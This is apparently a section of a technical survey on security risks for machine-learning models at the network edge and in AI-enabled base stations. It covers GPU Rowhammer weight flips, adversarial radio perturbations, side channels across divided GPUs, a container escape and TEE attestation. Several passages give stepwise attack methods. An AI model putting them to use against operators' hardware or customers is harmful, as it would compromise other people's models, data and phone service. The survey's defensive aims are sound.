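For a weight of 0.03125, the exponent *e* is 10, or 01010 in binary, and *m* is 0. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11010, or 26, and the weight becomes 2¹¹ = 2,048. The table compares this with weights stored as whole numbers. The 8-bit weights run from about −1.28 to 1.27 in steps of 0.01, and the 4-bit weights cover a similar range in steps of 0.16.

| Format | Bit flipped | Weight before | Weight after |
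|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit whole number | Top bit | 0.03 | −1.25 |
| 8-bit whole number | Lowest bit | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 4-bit whole number | Top bit | 0.48 | −0.80 |
| 4-bit whole number | Lowest bit | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 16-bit floating point | Top exponent bit | 0.03125 | 2,048 |
| 16-bit floating point | Lowest mantissa bit | 0.03125 | 0.03128 |

An attacker who can choose which bit to flip can do more damage to a floating-point weight than to a quantised one. One flip can make a floating-point weight larger than all the others put together, but it cannot push a whole-number weight outside the normal range. A random flip more often does noticeable damage to a quantised weight, but this rarely ruins the model. It has a one in four chance of hitting the top bit of a 4-bit weight, compared with a one in 16 chance of hitting the top exponent bit of a 16-bit floating-point weight. Quantised models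 are also vulnerable through their scaling factors, which are often stored as floating-point numbers, because a flip in one changes every weight that shares it.

### Rowhammer on graphics processors

An attacker can cause such flips with software alone. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Repeatedly reading one row makes charge leak from the rows beside it, and if enough leaks before the chip next refreshes its charges, a bit flips. This is called Rowhammer. Researchers had known of it in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it in the memory of a separate graphics processor, Nvidia's RTX A6000.

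Their attacker is an ordinary customer who takes turns with the victim on the same processor. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker measures how long pairs of memory reads take, which reveals which addresses lie in different rows of the same part of the chip.
2. The attacker hammers their own memory to find bits that flip. The most sensitive one needed about 12,300 reads of a neighbouring row between refreshes.
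3. The attacker gives up the piece of memory that contains a weak bit. A common memory manager for machine-learning software reuses freed memory immediately, so the victim's model loads into that piece.
4. The attacker hammers the neighbouring rows, which they still control.

The team found only eight weak bits in the parts of the memory it tested, but flipping just one could ruin a model. When the flip hit the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight, the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet50 fell from 80.26 per cent to 0.08 per cent, about the same as guessing among 1,000 categories. Four other models failed in the same way. Flips in the mantissa changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The attacker could not choose which weight to hit, so the team tried up to 50 positions per model, which took about 30 minutes. On average, it took eight attempts to destroy nearly all of a model's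 accuracy.

This is strong evidence that exponent flips are dangerous, but the team did not test quantised models. It did little damage to 32-bit floating-point models, because none of the bits it could flip lined up with the top exponent bit. The attack also makes a model useless, which an operator would soon notice. Making the model give one particular wrong answer would require more control over which bits flip.

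### What error-correcting memory stops

GPUHammer worked only with error-correcting memory switched off. This kind of memory stores extra check bits, here probably one byte for every 16 bytes of data, which let it correct any single flipped bit in such a group and detect any two. On the A6000, error correction uses about 6 per cent of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent. Nvidia recommends it as the main defence against Rowhammer.

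Later attacks flipped more bits and hit more useful targets. *GPUBreach* (2026) targets the processor's page tables, which record what part of memory each program may use. An ordinary user who corrupts an entry on an A6000 can access other programs' memory and eventually take over the whole computer. They could then write any weights they liked into a model, rather than relying on a flip to land in the right place.

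*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) then showed that error correction was not enough. Memory chips try to stop Rowhammer by tracking heavily used rows and refreshing their neighbours. Earlier attacks on GPUs overwhelmed the tracker with decoy rows, but spent most of their time reading the decoys. *GPUThor* found that the chip applies this protection only about once every 72 refresh intervals. Its attack concentrates on the rows beside the target for five intervals and reads only decoys in the sixth. This produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia GPU models, compared with 16 for GPUHammer.

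With so many flips, some fall in the same 16-byte group. On an A6000 with error correction switched on, about once an hour the attack caused an error that the memory could detect but not correct. Each one stopped every program on the processor and required a reset, which can take 20 minutes in a data centre. Three flips in one group are worse, because the memory may treat them as a single error and change the wrong bit when correcting it. After four days of preparation, the team used errors of both kinds to take control of the computer in under two minutes. The attack that relied on detected errors also required the IOMMU, a common memory safeguard, to be switched off.

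These results matter for edge servers that use one of the affected workstation cards. The attack did not work on the newer cards the team tried, or on those with the stacked memory common in large data centres. Phones and Jetson boards use different memory. According to Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, earlier researchers used Rowhammer to take over phones, but the GPUHammer and GPUThor teams did not attack models on them.

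An operator with an affected card should leave error correction on, because it still stops nearly all individual bit flips. The operator can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors and avoid sharing a card between customers who do not trust each other. Where the hardware supports it, the operator can give each customer a separate part of the memory chips, which keeps an attacker's rows away from the victim's. Periodically checking the weights in memory against a stored hash would catch changes that error correction misses, but each check requires reading the whole model again.

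### Changing a message on the radio link

Encryption alone does not prevent changes to a message. The 5G ciphers combine each data bit with a secret key bit, giving 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ. Suppose the data bit is 0 and the key bit is 1, so the phone sends 1. An attacker who relays the traffic changes this to 0, and the receiver then decrypts it as 1 instead of the original 0. The attacker does not need to know the key to flip the bit. If it is the top bit of an 8-bit feature, a 3 again becomes −125.

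An authenticated link stops this. The sender calculates a short code from the message and a secret key, and the receiver rejects any message whose code does not match. TLS always includes this check, while 5G makes it optional for user data. An app that uses TLS therefore discards altered features instead of computing on them.

This protection is hard to apply to the 6G designs that put features directly onto the radio wave, because noise changes every message slightly and an exact code would reject them all. The same problem affects wireless autoencoders, in which one neural network turns a message into a signal, another turns the received signal back into the message, and the designer trains them together. An attacker can then aim an adversarial perturbation at the receiving network. What arrives is

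*y* = *h* · *x* + *g* · *p* + *n*,

where *x* is the sender's signal, *p* is the attacker's, *n* is noise, and *h* and *g* describe what the air does to each signal on its way. An attacker who could edit a file would control the perturbation exactly. A radio attacker controls *p* but not *g*, which creates three difficulties:

- **Fading.** Suppose the sender's signal arrives as 0.6, the receiver reads any positive value as "yes", and the attacker sends −1 to push it below zero. If reflections halve the attacker's signal and reverse it, *g* is −0.5 and the perturbation arrives as +0.5. The receiver gets 1.1, and the attack has strengthened the right answer. At a frequency of 3.5 GHz, lengthening the signal's path by about 4 centimetres is enough to reverse it.
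- **Power.** A strong signal is easy to detect and drains a portable transmitter. If the perturbation may have only a hundredth of the sender's power, its amplitude can be only a tenth as large.
- **Timing.** A perturbation of +1 followed by −1 has to line up with the right parts of the message. If it arrives one step late, the +1 falls where the −1 should have been and pushes the wrong way.

### Radio attacks in simulation

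A dishonest relay avoids much of this trouble. A relay is a radio that passes signals from the sender to the receiver, so the receiver expects its transmissions and is already synchronised with them. *AI-Native Task-Oriented Semantic Communications over a Relay* (Sagduyu, Erpek and Yener, 2026) simulates a relay in a system that sends small pictures of ten kinds of object as learned radio signals. When the direct link was weak, an honest relay raised the receiver's accuracy in naming the object by up to 42 percentage points.

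The dishonest relay passes each signal through a small network that adds a perturbation, then scales the result back to the permitted power. The attacker trains this network in advance to make the receiver uncertain and to move its predictions away from those it would make without the attack. During the attack, the attacker doesn't need to know the right answer or do any further search. The attack reduced the receiver's accuracy by up to 89.42 per cent of its value without an attack. For example, a reduction that large would take accuracy from 80 per cent to about 8.5 per cent, slightly below guessing.

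The simulation included random fading and limited the relay's total power, which makes it more realistic than altering a stored input file directly. But the attacker knew all the weights of the receiver's object classifier. Authentication between neighbouring radios would not stop the attack, because the relay is a legitimate member of the network. If the relay only forwarded bits, the sender could attach a code that the relay could not forge. But this relay must transform the signal, so the receiver has nothing exact to check it against.

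Attackers outside the system face more of the difficulties of wireless transmission. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Disruption*, simulated four such attackers, each with 16 antennas and aiming at a different receiver of a wireless autoencoder. One network sets the attackers' power to limit their interference with one another's targets. A second network generates a perturbation suited to the current channel between attacker and receiver. The method caused more errors than five older ones and was more consistent as the channel changed.

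Jiang and colleagues assumed that the attackers, sender and receivers were synchronised and that the attackers had detailed information about the channels. They call the attack undetectable because the altered wave stayed close to the clean one, which is weaker evidence than showing that the attack escapes a detector designed to find it.

*Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (Ho, Lang and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who does not know the receiver's weights. The attacker's program starts with many candidate perturbations, keeps those that cause the most errors and combines them into new candidates. It tests them against several substitute receivers at once, in the hope that a perturbation that fools them all will also fool the real one. The team stresses that fading and poor synchronisation can spoil an attack over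 the air, but their basic formula adds the perturbation directly to the received signal, which corresponds to setting *g* to 1.

### Fooling Wi-Fi sensing

A person who walks or falls changes how Wi-Fi signals bounce around a room, and a Wi-Fi sensing model can recognise the activity from a receiver's measurements of those changes. The measurements are not messages that can be authenticated, and an attacker with a transmitter can disturb them directly. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes cite several over-the-air attacks, including WiAdv, which uses a radio to imitate gestures that nobody made.

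Their own evaluation used real recordings but added the perturbations digitally, after the receiver measured the channel and before the model processed the result. They consider this an upper bound on what a radio attacker could do. They tested five kinds of model, first limiting only the perturbation's energy, then smoothing the perturbation across frequencies, time and antennas as a real channel would.

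With the physical limits, the average success rate against activity recognition fell from 75.4 to 19.3 per cent on recordings from homes and offices. On laboratory recordings it fell from 53.5 to 27.1 per cent. If the attacker also had to practise on a different model, the rates were only 5.0 and 3.5 per cent. Studies that ignore the physics of radio therefore probably exaggerate the danger considerably.

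However, the upper bound is less certain than it seems. When the task was to identify people from the recordings made in homes and offices, attacks succeeded 2.2 per cent of the time without the physical limits and 5.4 per cent with them. Every perturbation that obeys the limits was also available to the unrestricted attacker, so the unrestricted search must have missed some that worked. A better search might raise the other figures too. The comparison between tasks is also uneven, because the attacker needed only to cause any wrong answer in activity recognition, but had to make the model name a chosen person in identification, which is harder.

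Gopalakrishnan and Hailes also tested adversarial training and randomised smoothing, which runs the model on many copies of the input with random noise added and takes the most common answer. Smoothing can guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size changes the result, but the device has to run the model repeatedly. Both defences mostly preserved accuracy on normal inputs. With adversarial training, almost no attacks on identification succeeded, although few had succeeded without it.

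| Study | How the perturbation reached the model | What the attacker knew |
|---|---|---|
| Sagduyu and colleagues | Simulated radio channel with fading | The weights of the network that names the object |
| Jiang and colleagues | Simulated radio channel with fading | The channels and the timing |
| Ho and colleagues | Simulation, added to the received signal | The receiver's weights, or only substitute receivers |
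| Gopalakrishnan and Hailes | Added digitally to real Wi-Fi recordings | The model's weights, or only a different model |

### Jamming

A jammer transmits noise and needs no knowledge of the model. Suppose a phone's signal arrives with a power of 15 and the background noise has a power of 1. The link can carry at most log₂(1 + 15) = 4 bits per symbol. A jammer that adds noise with a power of 4 reduces the signal-to-noise ratio to 15/5 = 3 and the limit to log₂(1 + 3) = 2 bits per symbol. Stronger jamming can stop the link altogether.

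On an authenticated digital link, jamming delays or prevents an answer but does not change it. Split inference is affected most because it sends so much data. In the test by Wu and colleagues, even slight packet loss and delay more than tripled the wait for the first token. With analogue features, jamming can also cause wrong answers, because the receiver keeps computing with whatever arrives. An adversarial perturbation can cause wrong answers with less power, but the attacker needs far more knowledge.

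Cryptography cannot prevent jamming. A radio can move to another frequency or aim its antennas away from the jammer, and a device can keep a smaller model to use when the link fails. That model has to be good enough for the task, especially if a wrong answer could hurt someone.

### Wasting energy and time

Some attacks leave the answer correct but increase the energy needed to compute it. Many phone chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and features often contain many zeros. If 60 of every 100 feature values are zero, the chip performs 40 multiplications. An attack that reduces the zeros to 40 makes the chip perform 60 multiplications, which is 50% more.

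According to Huang and colleagues, the attacker poisons the training data so that the finished model produces fewer zeros for every user. This requires access to the training process and may have no effect on a chip that does not skip zeros. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that one such attack increased battery consumption by 14 to 21 per cent on phones with two Snapdragon processors, although a table in their review lists 25 per cent. A developer can check for this by measuring the model's energy use on the target phone as well as its accuracy.

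Language models are an easier target because a user can ask for a very long answer. At the 41 milliseconds per token that Wu and colleagues measured, a 1,000-token answer occupies an edge server for 41 seconds if the server handles one request at a time. An operator can limit answer length and each customer's computing time. On a phone, the app can set similar limits and stop working in the background when the battery is low.

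## What risks arise when a base station also runs AI workloads?

Sharing a base station's computers with AI workloads can interrupt phone service and let one customer learn about another's work. Researchers have demonstrated both problems on a chip that mobile operators use in trials, though only in a laboratory and on cloud machines. By December 2026, most operators were still testing the idea of running outside customers' AI on their radio computers.

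### Inside a modern base station

*Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (Chih-Lin I, Hao Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the O-RAN Alliance, an industry group that writes open specifications for radio networks, divides a base station into three parts. The radio unit converts between radio waves and digital signals. The distributed unit does most of the remaining signal processing and schedules when each phone transmits. The central unit manages connections and exchanges data with the operator's core network.

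This division affects privacy because 5G air-interface encryption ends in the central unit. The distributed unit handles user data that is still encrypted, so an intruder there would see when each phone transmits and how much, but not the content. An intruder in the central unit could read any traffic that lacks further protection such as TLS. Some installations, such as the testbed in *SLA-Aware Distributed LLM Inference Across Device-RAN-Cloud* (2026), run the central unit, the distributed unit and language models on one computer cluster.

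The distributed unit does the heaviest computing, and in an AI-RAN a graphics processor (GPU) takes over much of it. The GPU's spare capacity can run AI for customers. Nokia (2026) offers the GPU as a plug-in card for its existing base stations, as a separate unit or inside a standard server. The GPU can be located away from the foot of the mast, but it has to stay within roughly 10 to 15 kilometres of the radio, according to RCR Wireless News' *The CPU vs. GPU debate has come for the AI-native cell tower*.

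Operators can also install control applications from independent suppliers. An rApp sets policy over seconds or longer, using measurements from many cells. An xApp acts on recent measurements, typically within 10 milliseconds to a second. For example, to save energy, an rApp might limit how many antennas a site may switch off, and an xApp would then choose a setting within that limit. The distributed unit makes the fastest decisions, once per radio time slot.

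### How far deployment has come

AI that tunes the radio network already runs on commercial networks. Tomás (2026) wrote in *AI in the RAN moves toward the scale test* that AT&T and Verizon reported better throughput and coverage from it. *Verizon and Ericsson Advance AI-Native RAN Operations with Nationwide EIC Rollout*, from the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, says one rApp raised Verizon's download throughput by up to 8.9 per cent. That figure is a best case from the companies that sell and use the software.

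Running customers' AI on the same machines is at an earlier stage. Nokia planned pilots for the end of 2026 and commercial sales in 2027. Its lead customer, T-Mobile US, expects mass deployment in 2028, according to Futurum's *Nokia's AI-RAN Platform Puts a Number on the Software-Defined RAN Bet*. Nokia's chief executive said in October that T-Mobile had completed a live voice call on the platform and that the Finnish operator Elisa had run voice, data and AI on it at the same time (Tomás, 2026, *Nokia says AI-RAN nears commercial deployment as radio networks grow 10%*). In late November, T-Mobile announced a further test without naming a supplier or any targets (de Looper, 2026, *T-Mobile teases world's first AI-RAN test before year-end*).

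The Japanese operator SoftBank has gone further than most in combining base stations with AI workloads. Its *From Proof-of-Concept to Commercial Deployment of AI-RAN* describes a trial in which one server handled 20 cells. The demonstration included robots controlled by language models. SoftBank has also linked its management software to Nokia equipment so that outside customers' AI can use spare capacity. It aims to introduce the system in its commercial network from financial year 2026.

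According to ABI Research, AT&T has ruled out GPUs at cell sites for now and runs customers' AI in regional data centres. STL Partners (2025) found that operators hesitate to mix network and AI workloads because of the risks to performance, security and reliability, and that there was little customer demand for it.

### Spying across a divided GPU

Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides one GPU into slices with their own processing circuits and memory. The testbed in *SLA-Aware Distributed LLM Inference Across Device-RAN-Cloud* reserves some slices for the radio software and runs language models on others. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) showed that information still leaks between slices on Nvidia's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one module.

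The GH200 saves time by moving frequently used data from the ordinary processor's memory to the GPU's. The counters that track this use, and the driver software that moves the data, serve all the slices. A spy with an ordinary user account and its own slice can exploit the driver as follows:

1. The spy's program reads the same block of data until the counter reaches 256, which makes the driver move the block.
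2. The program measures how long the move takes. It takes longer if the driver is busy with another customer's work.
3. The program repeats this thousands of times and records the pattern of delays.
4. A classifier, trained on recordings of known programs, identifies what the other customer is running.

The classifier identified which of 20 language models the victim was running about 94 per cent of the time. When the team trained a classifier on one cloud provider's machine and tested it on another's, accuracy was 72 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. The spy could also distinguish between programs that used only the CPU. The same method might work on base station software, but the team did not test any.

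For one small model, the spy estimated the combined length of the prompt and answer with an average error of 4.6 tokens. This is weak evidence of a threat to edge servers, because the test used only 20 prompts and the spy detected the end of each answer from the model's program shutting down. An edge server normally keeps a model loaded between requests, so that signal would be missing. To identify the model, the spy also relied heavily on the burst of activity when the model loads, which a spy who arrives later would not see.

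Two cooperating programs can use the shared counters to communicate at about 8,500 bits per second. If malicious software in a slice with no network access obtained a 2,048-bit secret key, it could therefore pass the key to a second program in another slice in about a quarter of a second.

Nvidia acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue, because the leaked information is coarse and customers who distrust one another do not share the link between the chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack doesn't require a shared link. The leak is coarse, and nobody used it to read any text, but MIG is supposed to isolate customers completely. Operators are trying out the same chip, and T-Mobile's trial with Nokia ran AI and radio processing on a single GH200 server, according to TelecomTV's *Nokia accelerates AI-RAN momentum with new partnerships driving path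 to AI-Native 6G*.

Servers with several GPUs can leak information through the links between those GPUs. *NVBleed* (Zhang and Marquez, 2025) found such leaks even between separate virtual machines on Google's cloud. A base station with one GPU has no such link. A tenant could learn more by timing a shared prompt cache or, on vulnerable cards, by using memory faults to take over the computer.

### Starving the radio

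An AI workload can bring down a cell even when no one intends harm. In *Eunoia*, Wu, Milenković and colleagues (2026) connected four emulated phones over the air to a laboratory 5G network and ran a large language model for controlling robots on the GH200 that also ran the network's radio software. Nothing limited the model's share of the GPU, and it used most of the multiprocessors, the blocks of circuits that do the GPU's arithmetic. The radio software began to miss its 3-millisecond deadline for processing the phones' signals. Errors accumulated, and the software stopped working after 120 seconds.

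The experiment tested interference, not an attack, but a customer could cause the same overload on purpose by submitting large jobs. Someone with no account on the machine might also cause an overload by sending long requests to an AI service running there.

An operator can prevent this by reserving part of the GPU for the radio. But the radio's needs change from one slot to the next, and a slot lasts a millisecond or less. According to *Weaver* (2026), resizing MIG slices takes about seven seconds, during which the GPU cannot do any work. That is at least 7,000 slots, so the operator has to reserve enough for the busiest moment and leave the excess idle the rest of the time.

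| Method | What it divides | Time to change the division | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIG | The GPU, into slices of preset sizes | About 7 seconds | Reserved capacity sits idle |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | A maximum share of multiprocessors for each program | About 0.3 seconds | Gives the radio no priority |
| Green Contexts | Groups of multiprocessors | Microseconds | Developers have to adapt each program |
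| Eunoia | Pairs of multiprocessors | Every slot | Early prototype |

Eunoia avoids most of the waste by predicting how much processing the radio will need. The distributed unit schedules each phone's data before the GPU processes it, so a small neural network can estimate the work in advance. The estimate is deliberately high, so actual demand should exceed it only once in 500 slots. The whole process takes less than 27 microseconds.

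The team compared Eunoia with two fixed divisions of the multiprocessors on an emulated network of up to 27 cells. Giving the radio 108 multiprocessors and the AI 24 kept the radio stable but slowed the AI's responses. Giving the radio 52 and the AI 80 reduced how much data phones could upload and sharply increased processing delays. Eunoia protected the radio about as well as the 108/24 division, and the robots got their first instruction sooner.

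These are good results for ordinary traffic. Eunoia kept the delay under 3 milliseconds for 99 per cent of uplink processing, but that figure doesn't show how late the slowest one per cent was. The team didn't test Eunoia against phones or AI customers trying to make its predictions fail.

Dividing the multiprocessors also leaves other parts of the GPU shared. A customer's program could flood the memory with requests and slow the radio without using any of the radio's multiprocessors. MIG separates memory as well, and *Stochastic AI Model Placement for AI-and-RAN Coexistence in 6G Networks* (2026) describes a system called Beaver that manages computing and memory together. Fixed MIG slices are the more cautious choice for customers the operator does not know, even though they leave some capacity idle. MIG itself has little effect on speed. In *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes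 in Edge GPU Systems* (2026), a slice covering the whole GPU was only slightly slower than the same GPU without MIG.

### Escaping from a container

Operators usually package each customer's software in a container, which keeps programs apart but lets them share one operating system. A flaw in the software that starts containers can therefore give a customer control of the whole machine.

In July 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw of this kind in the Nvidia software that gives containers access to a GPU. When this software started a container, it ran a helper program outside the container with full administrator rights. The helper accepted a setting from the customer's container that specified which code to load first. A customer could point that setting at their own code with a three-line container file. The attacker only needed to get their container started on a machine with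 the vulnerable version. Nvidia has fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-23266.

On a base station, a customer who escaped in this way could copy other customers' models, read their prompts or stop the radio software. MIG would not prevent this, because the attacker would control the operating system that sets up the slices.

A virtual machine protects customers better than a container because each customer gets a separate operating system. But Nazaraliyev and colleagues note that Nvidia's software for sharing one GPU among virtual machines does not support the type of processor in the GH200, so an operator who divides a GH200 among several customers has to rely on containers. Giving outside customers a separate server would avoid the weaker protection of containers, the spying and the competition for the GPU, but it would also remove much of the economic case for AI-RAN, which depends on selling capacity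 that the radio isn't using.

### Malicious or faulty control applications

An xApp can do harm without escaping its isolation, because its job is to change how the network behaves. One that steers traffic can send phones to an overloaded cell, and one that saves energy can shut down antennas during an emergency. A bug can cause the same harm as a malicious xApp. Two xApps that each work correctly can also conflict if one reduces a cell's capacity while the other moves phones into it.

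A malicious xApp may also be able to attack the controller that hosts it. In December 2023, the security company Trend Micro described several flaws in the O-RAN Software Community's open-source controller. One of them, CVE-2023-41627, involved the tables that the controller's components use to route messages. The software did not check who had sent a new table, so an attacker who had already got an xApp onto the controller could send a forged table and cut other components off. The flaw was in reference software, which research platforms such as X5G use, and commercial controllers may not have had it.

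A signed application, like a signed model, can still be faulty or malicious even if it comes from an approved supplier. Access control limits the damage it can do. For instance, an energy-saving xApp needs permission to change antenna settings, but not to choose which cell a phone should use.

An xApp can do harm using only the permissions it needs, so the base station should also enforce fixed limits, such as a minimum number of active antennas, that no xApp request can override. These limits also help when an attacker feeds false measurements to an xApp that is not itself malicious.

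Researchers have proposed dApps, which would run inside the distributed or central unit and act in less than 10 milliseconds. Chih-Lin I and colleagues explain that some algorithms need raw radio samples, which an xApp cannot obtain. Access to those samples would let a malicious dApp observe phones more closely than an xApp can. A slow dApp, even if it is not malicious, could take computing time from radio processing.

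### Stolen administrator accounts

An attacker with an administrator's password can bypass many of these protections. The management system installs applications, sets policies and allocates computing power, so one administrator account may give access to thousands of sites. SoftBank's system, for example, coordinates capacity for both AI and radio across equipment from Ericsson and Nokia.

Stolen passwords have already caused outages for mobile operators, though not through AI-RAN equipment. In January 2024, an intruder logged in to Orange Spain's account at RIPE, the registry for European internet addresses, and changed records that other networks use to check where to send traffic. Many customers lost internet access for several hours. The account had a weak password and no two-factor authentication.

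A physical security key for each administrator would prevent most thefts of this kind. Operators can also separate the accounts that manage customers' AI from those that manage the radio, and require two people to approve any change that affects many sites at once. The cryptographic key that signs applications needs at least as much protection as these accounts, because whoever steals it can make malicious software look genuine.

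### Moving a conversation to another site

Someone talking to an AI model from a moving car may leave the coverage area of the base station running the model. Chih-Lin I and colleagues list keeping such a session going as one of the problems 6G still needs to solve. The three main ways to do this expose the user's data differently.

The first site can send its key-value cache to the second. For Llama-3.1-8B, the cache for a 10,000-token conversation is about 1.3 GB, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link would carry in about a second. Like the features in split inference, the cache is as sensitive as the text, because anyone with the model's weights can recover the text from it.

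Alternatively, the first site can send only the text, which is tens of kilobytes, and the second can process it again. Reprocessing would take at least three seconds at the speed measured in an earlier test of the same model on a consumer graphics card. The second site sees the whole conversation in either case.

The third option is to leave the session at the first site and route the phone's traffic back to it. This adds some delay, but no other server receives the conversation. It is the best choice for private conversations unless the delay becomes a problem.

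A 5G handover usually gives the phone a new encryption key for the radio link, but that key doesn't protect a cache sent from one site's server to another's. The sites need to authenticate each other and encrypt the transfer. The second site also has to check that nobody has altered the cache, because false entries could change later answers. The first site should delete its copy. If another company runs the second site, the user is trusting that company too, probably without knowing it.

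### What standards and EU law require

Telecoms standards mostly protect the connections between components. 3GPP's requirements for sending models to phones describe what the network should be able to do and leave the security mechanisms to other specifications. One of these, TS 33.558, first issued with Release 17, covers mutual authentication between a phone and the servers that direct it to edge applications. The O-RAN Alliance's security specifications call for encrypted management connections and signed application packages. These measures make it harder to impersonate a component or install altered software, but a legitimate customer can still take timing measurements of a shared GPU driver.

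The European standards body ETSI addresses AI models more directly. Its TS 104 223, published in April 2025, sets out 13 principles for securing AI systems from design to disposal. The principles apply to AI in general and do not cover the timing demands of a radio network.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of connected hardware and software, including makers of base stations and control applications. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report, within 24 hours of learning of it, any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, even in products sold before that date. From 11 December 2027, new products must also meet security requirements, and manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years.

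Nokia's first commercial AI-RAN equipment could reach customers before that date, and most of the duties would then apply to it only if someone substantially modified it later. Nokia plans to use a software subscription to add AI features to equipment already in use. A feature that gave a base station a new purpose or made it riskier could count as a substantial modification.

The EU's AI Act is less likely to apply to AI that tunes the radio. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of critical digital infrastructure, meaning roughly that it protects people or equipment from physical harm. An rApp that improves download speeds would not normally qualify. A system that does qualify has to keep records, allow human oversight and resist attacks such as adversarial inputs. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025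 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

The duties for customers' AI on the same machine depend on what the AI does. A system that identifies people in camera footage may be high-risk wherever it runs, and the duties fall mainly on the companies that supply and use it, not on an operator that only rents out the computer.

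## How well does trusted hardware protect models and data at the edge?

Trusted hardware protects models and data well against other software on the same machine, but much less well against someone who can open the machine. Researchers have run a language model with eight billion weights entirely inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) of a phone-class chip, with a tolerable slowdown. Lower-overhead schemes that leave scrambled weights outside the TEE have mostly failed. In 2025 and 2026, researchers also broke the main server TEEs with equipment costing about $50 to $1,000.

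### How a machine earns the key to a model

Suppose a company wants to run its proprietary model on a mobile operator's edge server. The company sends the model encrypted and keeps the key until the server proves that it will handle the model safely.

The first protection is isolation, which means the processor keeps even the operating system out of the TEE's memory. But memory chips are separate from the processor, so an attacker could bypass isolation by tapping the wires between them. Server TEEs therefore also encrypt data on its way to the memory chips and decrypt it when it returns.

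The company still has to check from a distance that these protections are in place and that the right software is running. Remote attestation does this in seven steps:

1. During manufacture, the chip maker gives each processor a secret signing key and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the TEE starts, the processor calculates a hash of the software loaded into it. This hash is called the measurement.
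3. The software in the TEE creates a new pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays in the TEE, can decrypt it.
4. The company sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
5. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, its firmware version, the random number and the public key.
6. The company checks the signature, compares the measurement with the hash of the software it approved, and rejects outdated firmware.
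7. If everything matches, the company encrypts the model's decryption key with the public key and sends it. The TEE can now decrypt the model and run it.

A phone can make the same checks before sending a prompt, to confirm that the server's software will not store it or pass it on.

An attestation report identifies the software but not the machine's location or owner. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attacks that exploit this gap. The client verifies a legitimate server, but the attacker diverts the connection so that the client encrypts its data to a compromised server. The team tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others. It could be a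 particular problem for operators with thousands of sites running identical software, because one compromised site might impersonate any other.

### Phone TEEs and server TEEs

Most phones have Arm TrustZone, which divides the processor's work between the ordinary operating system and a second, smaller one for sensitive programs. Huang and colleagues also list protected virtual machines, which run beside Android in memory that Android cannot read.

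On servers, Intel SGX protects part of a program, while Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. A confidential GPU extends the protection to its own memory by blocking outside access, and it produces its own attestation report.

| Technology | What it isolates | Encryption | Where it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm TrustZone | A second operating system and its programs | None for memory | Most phones, and Arm boards such as the Jetson |
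| Protected virtual machines | A virtual machine beside Android | None for memory by default | Some newer Android phones |
| Intel SGX | Part of a program | Memory | Intel Xeon servers |
| Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | Memory | Recent Intel Xeon and AMD EPYC servers |
| Confidential GPU | Work on the graphics processor | Data sent to and from the virtual machine | Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations |

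An edge server has these protections only if its operator bought suitable hardware. A consumer graphics card like the one in Wu and colleagues' test server has no confidential mode. Phones lack the server technologies, according to *TZ-LLM*, so developers usually have to use TrustZone to protect models on them.

### Fitting a language model into TrustZone

Phone makers mostly use TrustZone for small programs, such as those that check fingerprints. *TZ-LLM* runs whole language models in it, the largest being Llama-3-8B. At eight bits per weight, this model's weights take up about 8 GB, and even the best-equipped phones have only 24 GB of memory in total.

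Reserving 8 GB permanently would leave too little for other apps. The TEE could instead claim the memory whenever the user asks a question, but TrustZone can protect only a few contiguous regions of memory, so the operating system first has to move other programs' data to free up a large enough region. On a test board with 16 GB, a simple version of this approach delayed the first token by 11.6 seconds. Starting the software took 2.3 seconds, moving other data up to 4.2, reading the weights from storage about 4, and decrypting them 0.9.

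Access to the accelerator was a bigger problem, because the ordinary operating system controls the phone's neural processing unit (NPU), which does matrix arithmetic much faster than the main processor. Without the NPU, Llama-3-8B took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt. Putting a second copy of the NPU's driver in the TEE would add about 60,000 lines of code, and a flaw in any of them could expose the TEE. Each switch between the two drivers would also take 32 milliseconds.

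The system hides most of the loading time by loading and computing at the same time. A model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the TEE can compute the first layer while it decrypts the second and reads the third from storage. After answering, it frees the memory used by the last layers first. If the phone has memory to spare, the early layers stay loaded and the next answer can start sooner.

The design splits the NPU driver so that ordinary and protected jobs can share the NPU. The ordinary operating system keeps the complex code that schedules jobs and manages power, while a driver of about 1,000 lines in the TEE runs the protected jobs. When a protected job's turn comes, this small driver locks the operating system out of the NPU's controls, waits for any ordinary job to finish, and only then lets the NPU read protected memory. It also numbers the jobs so that a compromised operating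 system cannot repeat or reorder them.

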